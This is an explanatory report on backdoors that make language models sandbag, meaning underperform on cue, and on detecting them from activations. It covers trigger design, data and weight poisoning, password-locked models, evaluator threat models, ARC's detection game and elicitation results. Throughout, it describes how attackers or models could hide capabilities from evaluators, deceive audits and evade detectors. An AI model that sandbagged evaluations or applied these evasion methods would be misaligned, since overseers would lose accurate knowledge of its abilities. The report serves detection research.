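# Finetuned Backdoors That Make Language Models Underperform: Threat Model and Detection from Activations

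## Backdoors, sandbagging and what activations are

An attacker who can train a language model can make it fail at a chosen task, or appear unable to do it, under conditions the attacker chooses, while it works as before the rest of the time. Developers, regulators and customers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it, so such a model can seem weaker or more dependable than it is. Researchers have built models like this, called model organisms, so that they know what each one was trained to do. They then try to detect them from their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

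### Finetuning, triggers and poisoning

A language model consists of large matrices of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A company first trains a model on a vast body of general text, then finetunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which shifts the weights towards a particular task or manner. Anyone who has both versions can subtract each original matrix from its finetuned counterpart. As Khilar points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the difference is exactly the change that finetuning made to that matrix. Most of this change concerns the ordinary task, and the part that implements any hidden behaviour is mixed in with it.

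Finetuning can also leave the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrices and trained a pair of thin matrices, B and A, beside some of them. Where the original matrix W₀ turned an incoming vector x into W₀x, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

The add-on is called an adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. The owner can share the adapter as a separate file, or add BA to W₀ and share the sum, which is the same size as the original model and runs at the same speed. Someone who receives the merged version sees no adapter and has no simple way to tell what changed without the original to compare it with.

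A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody deliberately put into a model and that appears only under a particular condition. For example, a model might solve arithmetic problems correctly unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it gets them wrong. The phrase is the trigger, and the wrong answers are the payload. Trying to guess the trigger is hopeless. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about fifty thousand of them, so there are about six billion billion possible four-token triggers.

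Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model still answers correctly. Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities, and a trigger made them agree with whatever wrong city the user had suggested. Their attack success rate was near 1.00, while clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88. A large drop in clean accuracy would expose the backdoor, because the owner would notice that the model had got worse.

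In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor very close to the arithmetic example. They trained adapters for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model with public weights, so that it failed school-level maths word problems whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating an external audit. The marker reduced accuracy from 54% to 2%, and from 72% to 2% on a larger model from the same family. Scores on multiple-choice exam questions and on bare arithmetic moved by two points at most, so the failure can be narrow. In two of five later retrainings, however, the marker also raised arithmetic scores.

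*GradSentry* (2026), a paper on filtering corrupted training examples, lists rare words, fixed sentences, particular grammatical structures and whole writing styles as possible triggers. It covers attacks on language models in general, and underperformance is only one possible payload.

Adversaries install backdoors through poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters directly. With data poisoning, the victim unknowingly installs the backdoor by finetuning on the data, while with model poisoning the victim downloads weights that someone has already tampered with. NIST also says that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will encounter it and become suspicious. Backdoors for underperformance can relax this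 requirement, because the trigger can be input that looks like a test, which evaluators see constantly but ordinary users rarely see.

### Sandbagging, with and without a strategist

In sport, a sandbagger plays below their ability to gain a later advantage. Researchers had already applied the word to AI systems in several senses before *AI Sandbagging* (Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defined it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". An earlier post from the same project, *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* (2024), explains each part of the definition. "Strategic" means the developer or the AI system underperforms because it believes it will benefit. "Underperformance" means the system shows ability well below the best that current methods could bring out. "Evaluation" restricts the term to tests of what a system can do, excluding everyday use and tests of how well-behaved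 it is.

The strategic condition excludes accidents. In one of the post's hypothetical cases, a company's training data happens to include transcripts of weaker models taking a well-known exam. The company's model learns their wrong answers and scores below its ability, though a little finetuning would probably restore the score. This still isn't sandbagging under the definition, because nobody intended the model to underperform.

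The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses "sandbagging" more broadly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a model "concealing its true capabilities", and the Institute's summary of the same work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, describes models that "underperform during testing". Despite the word "concealing", Taylor and colleagues include cases that nobody planned. For example, a developer may try to remove a dangerous skill but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing requests, only for it to do poor work without saying so.

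A poisoned model does not fit these definitions neatly. The strategy is the attacker's, and the model needs no goal, no awareness of being tested and no notion of doing badly. A learned rule that ties a phrase to wrong answers is enough. Read literally, the narrower definition may not even cover this case, because it counts as "developer" only an entity responsible for the system under evaluation, which excludes an outsider who slips corrupted examples into somebody else's data. It seems natural to say that a model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test by design rather than from weakness, whoever the designer was. The absence of intention matters more than the wording, because a detector built to recognise signs of deceit may find none in a model that merely follows a rule.

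### What a low score can mean

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define hidden capabilities in terms they acknowledge are informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from someone who does not know which prompt would bring it out. It is therefore very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt nobody has tried might bring it out.

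The presence of a hidden ability is easier to establish, at least for whoever made the model, who can supply the condition that restores performance and check the score. The first sandbagging model that Soopal and colleagues trained scored 53.3% without the audit marker and 1.7% with it. A small model that was simply weak scored 36.5% without the marker and 34.0% with it. In a failed version of the attack, training had destroyed the ability instead of hiding it, and the model scored 1.5% either way. An evaluator who saw only the runs with the marker would therefore see nearly the same score from the model that could do the maths and the one that no longer could. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran between attackers and detectors, a model counted as a sandbagger only if the restoring condition raised its score on some test by at least ten percentage points, with statistical significance,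 and gave no help with the task itself.

It is hard to tell whether training has destroyed an ability or only hidden it. Developers sometimes use unlearning, a family of methods meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, but Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which the supposedly removed ability came back under the right prompt. Open refusal is easier to recognize because the evaluator can see it in the transcript. It doesn't show whether the model has the ability, but the evaluator won't mistake it for an honest attempt.

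A sandbagging model's wrong answers occasionally give it away. On a four-option test, somebody who knows nothing gets about a quarter right by luck, and scoring well below that requires knowing the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this principle from clinical psychology, which uses it to catch patients who exaggerate an impairment. But when the small language models in that study were told to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option. A model finetuned to score at chance would not produce a below-chance score either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such model, a version of Google's Gemma-2 that is near random on multiple-choice questions until its trigger appears and competent afterwards. Telling it apart from a weak model would normally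 mean reading many of its answers.

Elicitation is any attempt to bring out a model's full ability, whether by prompting, disturbing its internals or training it further. Elicitation and detection are separate aims. Further training may restore a sandbagging model's score and also improve a model that wasn't sandbagging but had room to learn. If both improve, the evaluator still doesn't know which one was sandbagging.

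### Two ways round for the trigger

The Gemma model is an example of a password-locked model, which underperforms unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the design as a stand-in for models with hidden capabilities. The password can be a general feature of the prompt. In one of their variants, the model did well on maths problems in English but poorly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation. Triggered underperformance is the reverse, where the model performs normally until a trigger makes it fail. Both kinds of model can perform well or badly, but they differ in which behaviour an evaluator sees by default.

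| | Password-locked model | Triggered underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, condition absent | Low score; the model looks weak | Normal score; the model looks sound |
| Test that contains the condition | Full ability appears | The model fails |
| Likely wrong conclusion | It cannot do this | It does this reliably |
| Bad mode active in the evaluator's tests | Nearly always | Only if a test contains the trigger |

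The labels depend on which prompts an observer uses. Soopal and colleagues built models that work until an audit marker appears in the prompt, so the models are triggered by construction. But an auditor whose every prompt contained the marker would see the behavior described in the left-hand column.

### Activations and the residual stream

Weights stay fixed once training has ended, whereas activations are new for every prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer begins by giving each token of the text a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen 2.5-3B. Each layer reads the vector at its own position and those at earlier positions, computes something from them, and adds the result to what was there:

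new vector = old vector + the layer's contribution.

This running vector is the residual stream. The model has one at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token. Researchers can save a copy of the vector after any layer. A detector may be as simple as a linear probe, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the saved numbers.

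Suppose a model answers a problem correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it. The weights are identical in both runs, and all the information that reaches the output passes through the residual stream, so a difference large enough to change the answer must appear in the activations there. But adding a phrase to a prompt changes any model's activations, and a detector has to distinguish the changes that matter. The argument also applies only to runs that include the trigger. On ordinary prompts, a model with triggered underperformance may compute almost exactly what a clean model would. A password-locked model does underperform on ordinary prompts, but then the evaluator has no good run to compare with the bad one.

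For that reason, many methods compare the suspect model with a reference model that the evaluator trusts to be clean. However, even an innocent adapter changes activations, because the LoRA formula above adds the term BAx on every prompt, whatever the adapter was trained to do. The natural control is therefore a benign finetune, which is a model finetuned in a similar way but without hidden underperformance.

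### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A detector usually gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold that someone has to choose. The true positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either.

Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags both backdoored models and one of the three clean ones. A threshold of 0.8 flags one backdoored model and no clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and AUROC (or AUC) is the area under it. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here the backdoored model scores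 higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples, so a detector with a perfect AUROC can still have a bad threshold. Soopal and colleagues had a probe that scored every example from a sandbagging adapter higher than every example from a benign one, giving an AUROC of 1.000. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it still flagged 25.5% of the benign adapter's examples. The examples were also all answers to maths questions from a single pair of models, so the perfect AUROC doesn't show how well the probe would work on another model.

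The last complication is rarity. Imagine 1,000 models of which 10 are backdoored, and a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 2% of the 990 clean models, which is about 20. So it flags about 29 models in all, and only 9 of them, or 31%, are backdoored. In general, if p is the share of backdoored models,

share of flags that are right = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

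where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For even half the flags to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Had 500 of the 1,000 models been backdoored, the same detector would have flagged 450 of them along with 10 clean ones, and 98% of its flags would have been right. The detector's AUROC could be identical in both collections.

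## The threat model: who would make a model underperform, and what a defender can know

Different people might secretly want a model to underperform. A company might train its own model to do badly on a safety test. It would control every step and could check the result as often as it liked. A contractor who slips bad examples into another company's training data controls only a little text and may never see the finished model. What attackers want and control determines where the model underperforms, and therefore what a defender might find.

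### Attackers and what they control

The attacker with the most access is the developer. Under many AI companies' safety plans, a model that scores high on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, gets stronger safeguards. Safeguards can cost money and delay a release, so a developer may prefer a low score. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a hidden capability could then reach the public with too little protection, without its users or outside experts understanding the risk.

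Such a developer wants to preserve the ability in order to use or sell it later. The low score also has to look genuine. In Taylor and colleagues' game, one of the attacking side's models did badly on many tests, on the theory that general weakness would look less suspicious than a single dip. Another did badly only on hacking exercises, which gave evaluators fewer chances to catch it.

Evaluators with enough access further limit what the developer can do. In the game, the evaluators had the model weights and could read every prompt, including the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's text. An odd phrase that appeared only in tests might have stood out, and both models underperformed by default rather than in response to such a phrase. The rules also barred the attackers from training a model against activation-based detectors, to represent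 evaluators who keep those methods in reserve. A real developer who learned which detectors the evaluators planned to use could train against them.

Someone who poisons another company's finetuning data has far less control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will. Companies often get finetuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to plant text on the public web. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also point to crowdsourced and community datasets, which are hard to vet.

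The poisoner's motives are more speculative. A rival might want a product to fail for certain customers or look weak on a public benchmark, and an employee might want to lower a dangerous-capability score without the company's knowledge. The poisoner only partly knows how the model will be trained. The owner may filter the data, dilute it with clean examples or train the model further afterwards, and any of these could weaken the backdoor.

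A supplier publishes a finished model or adapter for others to download. Suppliers control training as completely as a malicious developer does, but only until release. Users then finetune the model again, merge it with others or compress it, and the backdoor has to survive these changes. According to Li and colleagues, later finetuning easily overwrites backdoors that came from poisoned data, which is one reason researchers have also studied attacks that edit the weights directly.

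The condition need not be in the prompt. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Egashira and colleagues in which the published model behaves normally until the user quantizes it, that is, stores its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Gloaguen and colleagues built models whose backdoors appear only after the user finetunes the models on ordinary data. One of these backdoors made the model refuse needlessly, which is close to underperformance, but they tested only models with up to three billion weights. In both cases, an evaluator who examined the published model would probably see normal behaviour.

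A model can have a hidden ability even if nobody has attacked it. Unlearning can fail to remove an ability because finetuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact (Jain and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues). Removing the wrapper restores the original behaviour. Anti-refusal training can fail because poor answers aren't refusals, so it may leave them unchanged or even encourage them.

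When underperformance is accidental, nobody has a password that would unlock the ability and prove it is there, but nobody has tried to hide the signs either. Taylor and colleagues think their deliberately trained models may be harder to detect than accidental ones, partly because a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about it in writing. An evaluator therefore gains little from reading its reasoning.

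### Matching the trigger to the goal

An attacker who wants to deceive evaluators needs the model to underperform in tests. A password-locked model does this even if the attacker knows little about the tests. But anyone without the password also gets the weak model, so the developer has to give customers the password or insert it into their prompts automatically, and someone may leak it. If the trigger is test-like text instead, ordinary users get the full model, but the attacker has to guess what the tests will look like. Evaluators who change the test format may see the model's full ability by luck.

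To sabotage a model's work after deployment, an attacker needs a rare trigger that makes the model underperform. The model has to pass its tests, or nobody will deploy it, and then fail for a particular user, topic or date. A password-locked model would be nearly useless for this, because a buyer would reject it after the first trial. The hard part is choosing a trigger that comes up when it matters but that testers don't meet by accident.

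Wrong answers are also harder to detect than most payloads, such as malicious commands, which leave a record that a security team can find. A wrong answer to a hard problem looks like an ordinary mistake, and the victim may need to see many of them, all under the same condition, before noticing a pattern.

### How hard is it to plant a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment on data poisoning. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Attacks would then become less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more text and would need more poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. A hundred documents weren't enough,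 but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

The backdoor made the models produce random text when a trigger phrase appeared, and otherwise they wrote normally. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeable damage, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. In a further experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

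In finetuning experiments, which are closer to this report's subject, the team planted a trigger that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when the team finetuned it through OpenAI's public service, so an attacker doesn't need access to the weights.

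None of these behaviours is sandbagging. Gibberish is a much cruder failure than a fluent wrong answer on one subject, and anyone who saw it would know that something had broken. In its account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, some of which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The audit-marker backdoor built by Soopal and colleagues shows that finetuning can produce narrow underperformance, but in their experiment the attacker ran the training. Neither that experiment nor the gibberish result shows whether a few hundred examples in somebody else's dataset would do the same.

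Whether these backdoors persist is also uncertain. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly when the team continued training on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main obstacle was getting any of their own text into the training set, and rarely the number of documents.

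A published model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and in February 2026 Microsoft pointed out that the two call for different defences. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but poisoned weights contain no program for them to find. An attacker who can edit the weights doesn't need to retrain the model to add a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published in November, describes a demonstration called Lazarus, in which researchers gave an AI agent a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up a network. The agent passed its evaluations but ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, which could be as ordinary as a change of date.

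*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. An attacker would need to change the stored weights, which they could do through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. The threat therefore extends to models that a company builds for itself, as the researchers stress in a passage quoted in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code.

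These payloads are commands rather than wrong answers, so they show how an attacker could get a backdoor into a model but are only indirect evidence about underperformance. Microsoft's detection advice also applies only partly to finetuned backdoors. According to Pogorelec, the company recommends comparing each model with its declared original, because honest finetuning changes the weights broadly while an implanted neuron shows up as a large change in a few places. A finetuned backdoor would change the weights broadly too, so a search for large, concentrated changes would probably miss it.

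An attack's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another. When Li and colleagues reran representative attacks under the same conditions, weight edits that had worked on older models lost much of their effect on modern open ones. Earlier researchers had reported that a backdoor transferred almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models, but this transfer failed entirely in the models of one to four billion parameters that Li and colleagues tried.

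### What a defender has to work with

Defenders differ as much as attackers do. A developer checking whether someone poisoned a model may know everything except what the attacker intended, while a paying chatbot customer sees only text.

| Resource | Who is likely to have it | What it allows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Any customer | Tests of behaviour | No view of activations |
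| Full weights | Developers, users of open models, some outside evaluators | Reading activations, adding noise, retraining | Nothing in the weights marks a difference as harmful |
| Clean original model | Developers, users who trust the published base | Comparing weights and activations | Harmless finetuning also shows up |
| Training data | A developer whose data someone poisoned | Searching for suspicious examples | A malicious developer or supplier can withhold it |
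| The attack's aim | An evaluator checking one named ability | Tests and probes for that behaviour | Other behaviours go unnoticed |

A defender who has the clean original model can still struggle to tell sandbagging from harmless finetuning. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish their sandbagging adapter from the base model, and it also flagged at least 99% of the examples from each of two harmless adapters.

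Outside evaluators may not have the original model. If a company trains a model from scratch and then makes it sandbag, the only clean version is on the company's computers. Taylor and colleagues built this problem into their game. The defenders had a smaller, weaker model they could trust, but they were not allowed to work out which public model each suspect model came from. They also had only 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, spread over five models.

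Many defences also rely on a few examples of the harm the defender expects. Li and colleagues warn that such a defence may fail or even backfire if the attacker intended a different harm.

### Does a defender have to know the attack's aim?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models for a benchmark in 2026, argue that no one can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted.

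1. Only a backdoor that would pass an ordinary audit needs a defence, because nobody would deploy a model that failed one. Such a "good" backdoor preserves the model's capabilities and its reasonable behaviour.
2. Every model already contains a near-infinite number of things that work like backdoors. A prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish, for example.
3. What sets a real backdoor apart is that it is malicious, and the mechanism doesn't show this. A search for conditional behaviour in general will therefore turn up many false positives.
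4. A good backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

They also assume that the defender can't see the training data, since an attacker can delete the poisoned examples and an outside auditor may never have had access to them. Their defender knows the attacker's aim and has the model's weights, but has to find the trigger.

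The Spanish example shows that an untargeted search will raise false alarms, not that detection is impossible. How much the false alarms matter depends on how many there are and how easily someone can check them. A detector that ranked the real backdoor among its top ten candidates would still help a person willing to read ten prompts.

The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is true "almost tautologically", as Hughes and colleagues put it, because any backdoor that a detector found could be dismissed as not good enough. It is more useful to ask whether the backdoors people actually make leave traces inside the model as well as in its output. The group's workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models, though none reliably found the backdoors themselves. The group describes these models as crude, so a more careful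 attacker might leave fewer traces. Knowing what a backdoor was meant to do wasn't enough to find its trigger, because searches for it tended to turn up jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training without any backdoor.

The argument doesn't fit underperformance well. A password-locked model breaks the rule about preserving capabilities, but it passes a dangerous-capability audit because it appears to lack the capability. It isn't dormant either, since it behaves badly in every ordinary test and the evaluator has to interpret that behaviour. An evaluator who doubts a low score on a hacking test also already knows roughly what the suspected aim is. The argument applies better to sabotage, where a customer can't list every task on which a model might fail.

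*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai, argues instead that an auditor who receives a finished model knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour but still has to certify the model. The auditor therefore can't use defences that require this knowledge.

Their alternative relies on the hidden behaviour being rare. A hidden behaviour is useful only if it doesn't show on ordinary prompts, so a collection of them will rarely elicit it. If the defender trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on such a collection, the clean model should learn the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. The two models should then diverge on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble ones that do. The defender needs access to the suspect's activations, a clean public model and around ten thousand ordinary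 prompts. A password-locked model works properly when given the password, so in that case the task it fails without the password must be rare in the collection.

The defender also needs a larger set of test prompts, some of which happen to fall near the trigger, and this requirement reintroduces a little knowledge of the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write their test prompts without telling it that any backdoor existed. But they also specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That seems fair when the trigger is a topic or a tone, but not when it is an arbitrary string of characters, because no prompts are close to such a string in meaning.

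Someone must still read the highest-scoring prompts and decide whether the difference is malicious or a harmless quirk, which requires some idea of what an attacker might want. The Spanish example showed the same need at an earlier stage. It seems possible to notice an anomaly without knowing the attacker's aim, but much harder to judge it.

In its February post, Microsoft agrees with Haselhorst and colleagues that meaningful detection must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. But Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response. A trigger for underperformance usually doesn't produce one, because the wrong answers differ from one maths problem to the next. So how well a detector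 works can depend on the kind of behaviour, even when the defender doesn't have to specify it.

### A game between attacker and defender

Theory can say more exactly when detection is possible, though for a much simpler kind of model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, sets out the main results. ARC was interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Such a system would resemble a backdoored model, though no attacker would have made it that way.

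ARC distinguishes static detection, which decides before a model is used whether any input would make it misbehave, from dynamic detection, which decides at run time only whether the current input is a trigger for that model. Dynamic detection would be enough against sabotage, since a user could discard the answer to any flagged input. An evaluator could also run a dynamic detector on each test question to learn whether to trust the score.

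ARC studied dynamic detection as a game, using functions that answer only yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class of functions F, and a distribution D from which inputs come.
2. Chance picks a trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but it may differ on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
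4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

In symbols, the attacker's choice must satisfy

f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the two differ. Either function could then be the original, and the defender could do no better than guess. Picking the trigger at random, after the attacker has committed to f, prevents this.

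ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of F. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with every possible combination of yes and no. It also controls how many random examples a learner needs to learn a function from the class. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights.

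The defender wins by relearning the original function. They draw random inputs, record the suspect model's answers and train a new model on these pairs. With about d examples, the backdoor affects at most εd of them in expectation. If εd is far below one, the training data most likely contains only original behaviour. The defender repeats this several times and flags the input being tested if the suspect model's answer differs from the new models' majority vote.

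Suppose d is one million. If the backdoor affects one input in a billion, a million examples will contain 0.001 affected ones on average, so the copies will almost certainly be clean. If it affects one input in a thousand, they will contain about 1,000, and the copies may learn the backdoor too. The defender can therefore expose a behaviour when it is too rare to learn from random examples, because the copies learn everything else. The detector of Haselhorst and colleagues works in much the same way, but it uses activations instead of answers and a single copy instead of a vote.

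Theorists have shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that in the worst case a defender with realistic computing power cannot detect a backdoor, whether judging the whole model or a single input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a backdoor that precise.

Several of the game's assumptions fail for language models finetuned to underperform. Attackers choose the trigger, and they have good reason to pick a recognisable category, such as exam questions, over a random input. ARC regards the random trigger as a simple proxy that makes defence possible at all, and doubts that strategies that depend on it would carry over to deceptive alignment.

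The assumption that misbehaviour is rare can also fail. ARC expects ε to be small in deceptive alignment because ordinary training would reveal and correct frequent misbehaviour. But when the developer is the attacker, training puts the misbehaviour there. A password-locked model answers differently from the original model on nearly every question of the kind it fails. If it failed at maths and the defender trained copies on its answers to maths problems, the copies would also be bad at maths. They would agree with the locked model, so the defender would flag nothing.

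If d is about seven billion for a model with seven billion weights, the theorem also covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one prompt in seven billion. A trigger that fired on anything resembling a test would be far more common. This limit may be too pessimistic, since ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Real networks often learn from fewer examples than the theory requires, which would help the defender.

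Disagreement is stronger evidence of sandbagging in the game than in practice, because two honest language models will answer many hard questions differently. A single disagreement on a hard question is therefore weak evidence, and the defender would need to know roughly how often honest copies disagree.

ARC sees more promise in information about how a model was trained, which might make detection feasible even in the worst case. A company that fears a poisoner can keep its datasets, training logs and intermediate versions of the model to help with detection. If the company is the attacker, outside evaluators would have to get those records from it and check that they were genuine.

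## Finetuning experiments that implant hidden underperformance

It is fairly easy to train a language model to fail on cue, but harder to limit the failure to that cue and the chosen task. The failure may also disappear if someone else trains the model further. Since 2024, researchers have tested each of these points on models they built themselves.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues worked mostly with models of about seven billion parameters. They finetuned each one to imitate a much weaker model's genuine attempts whenever the password was missing, so that the poor answers would look like ordinary mistakes. The tasks were programming, competition maths, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and multiple-choice exam questions. When the team left a category of problems out of the training, the models still underperformed on it.

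The team then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, finetuning on a single correct example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

The examples didn't have to cover the subject being restored. Correct answers from one area of maths restored the others, and in a model that hid both programming and maths, examples of one helped bring back the other. This mostly held even when each area had its own password, so the model seems to have learned something closer to one shared lock than a separate lock for each area. Separate passwords also made the locking less effective, because the models did worse with the right password and better without it. The effect was strongest when the areas were hard to tell apart, such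 as different difficulty levels of the same kind of problem. An attacker who wanted a model to fail only on hard problems might therefore have the same difficulty.

Low-quality training examples limited how much performance finetuning recovered. After training on answers from a mediocre model, the password-locked model outperformed that model but often did far worse than it did with the password.

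Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it any, was even less reliable because it only works if the model sometimes produces a correct answer. It recovered most of the programming ability, but for maths Greenblatt and colleagues had used such a weak model that the locked model, which imitated it, produced almost no correct answers to reward.

Finetuned locks might be easy to undo because finetuning changes a model only superficially. To test this, the team trained tiny transformers, with 18 million weights, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some had the lock from the start of training, and others got it through finetuning. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small. This suggests that the results don't depend entirely on finetuning being superficial, although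 experiments on such small models can't establish this for large ones.

Van der Weij and colleagues studied underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities in *AI Sandbagging*. Soopal and colleagues report that the paper found both prompting and finetuning could make models underperform on those tests while keeping their general performance. According to Taylor and colleagues, it also showed that models could adjust their performance to resemble a less capable system. That would help an attacker, who needs the model's low scores to look genuine.

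Later work repeated the password-locked design on more and larger models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on school science questions. They measured the strength of a lock, and the success of an attempt to open it, like this:

gap = score with the password − score without it

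share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / gap

If a model scores 90% with the password, 10% without it and 82% after elicitation, the gap is 80 points and the share recovered is 72/80, or 90%. The average gaps in the eleven models ranged from 77 to 98 points, so the locks were very strong by this measure. Finetuning on correct answers still recovered at least 90% of the gap on average in every model. In some it recovered slightly more than 100%, meaning the finetuned model scored higher than it had with the password. The gaps were smaller for programming, between 24 and 58 points in four models.

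Le and colleagues also rebuilt a hardened lock from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. Finetuning recovered less than a fifth of the performance gap, though the same method had worked on all eleven ordinary locks. The model still performed almost normally with the password, so the ability was intact. An evaluator who finetunes a model and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that it has no hidden abilities.

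### What survives further training

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write code with security holes when a trigger was present, then gave them safety training meant to make them helpful and harmless. The backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a paper on harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, reports that such behaviour also survived finetuning and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the behaviour developers want to remove.

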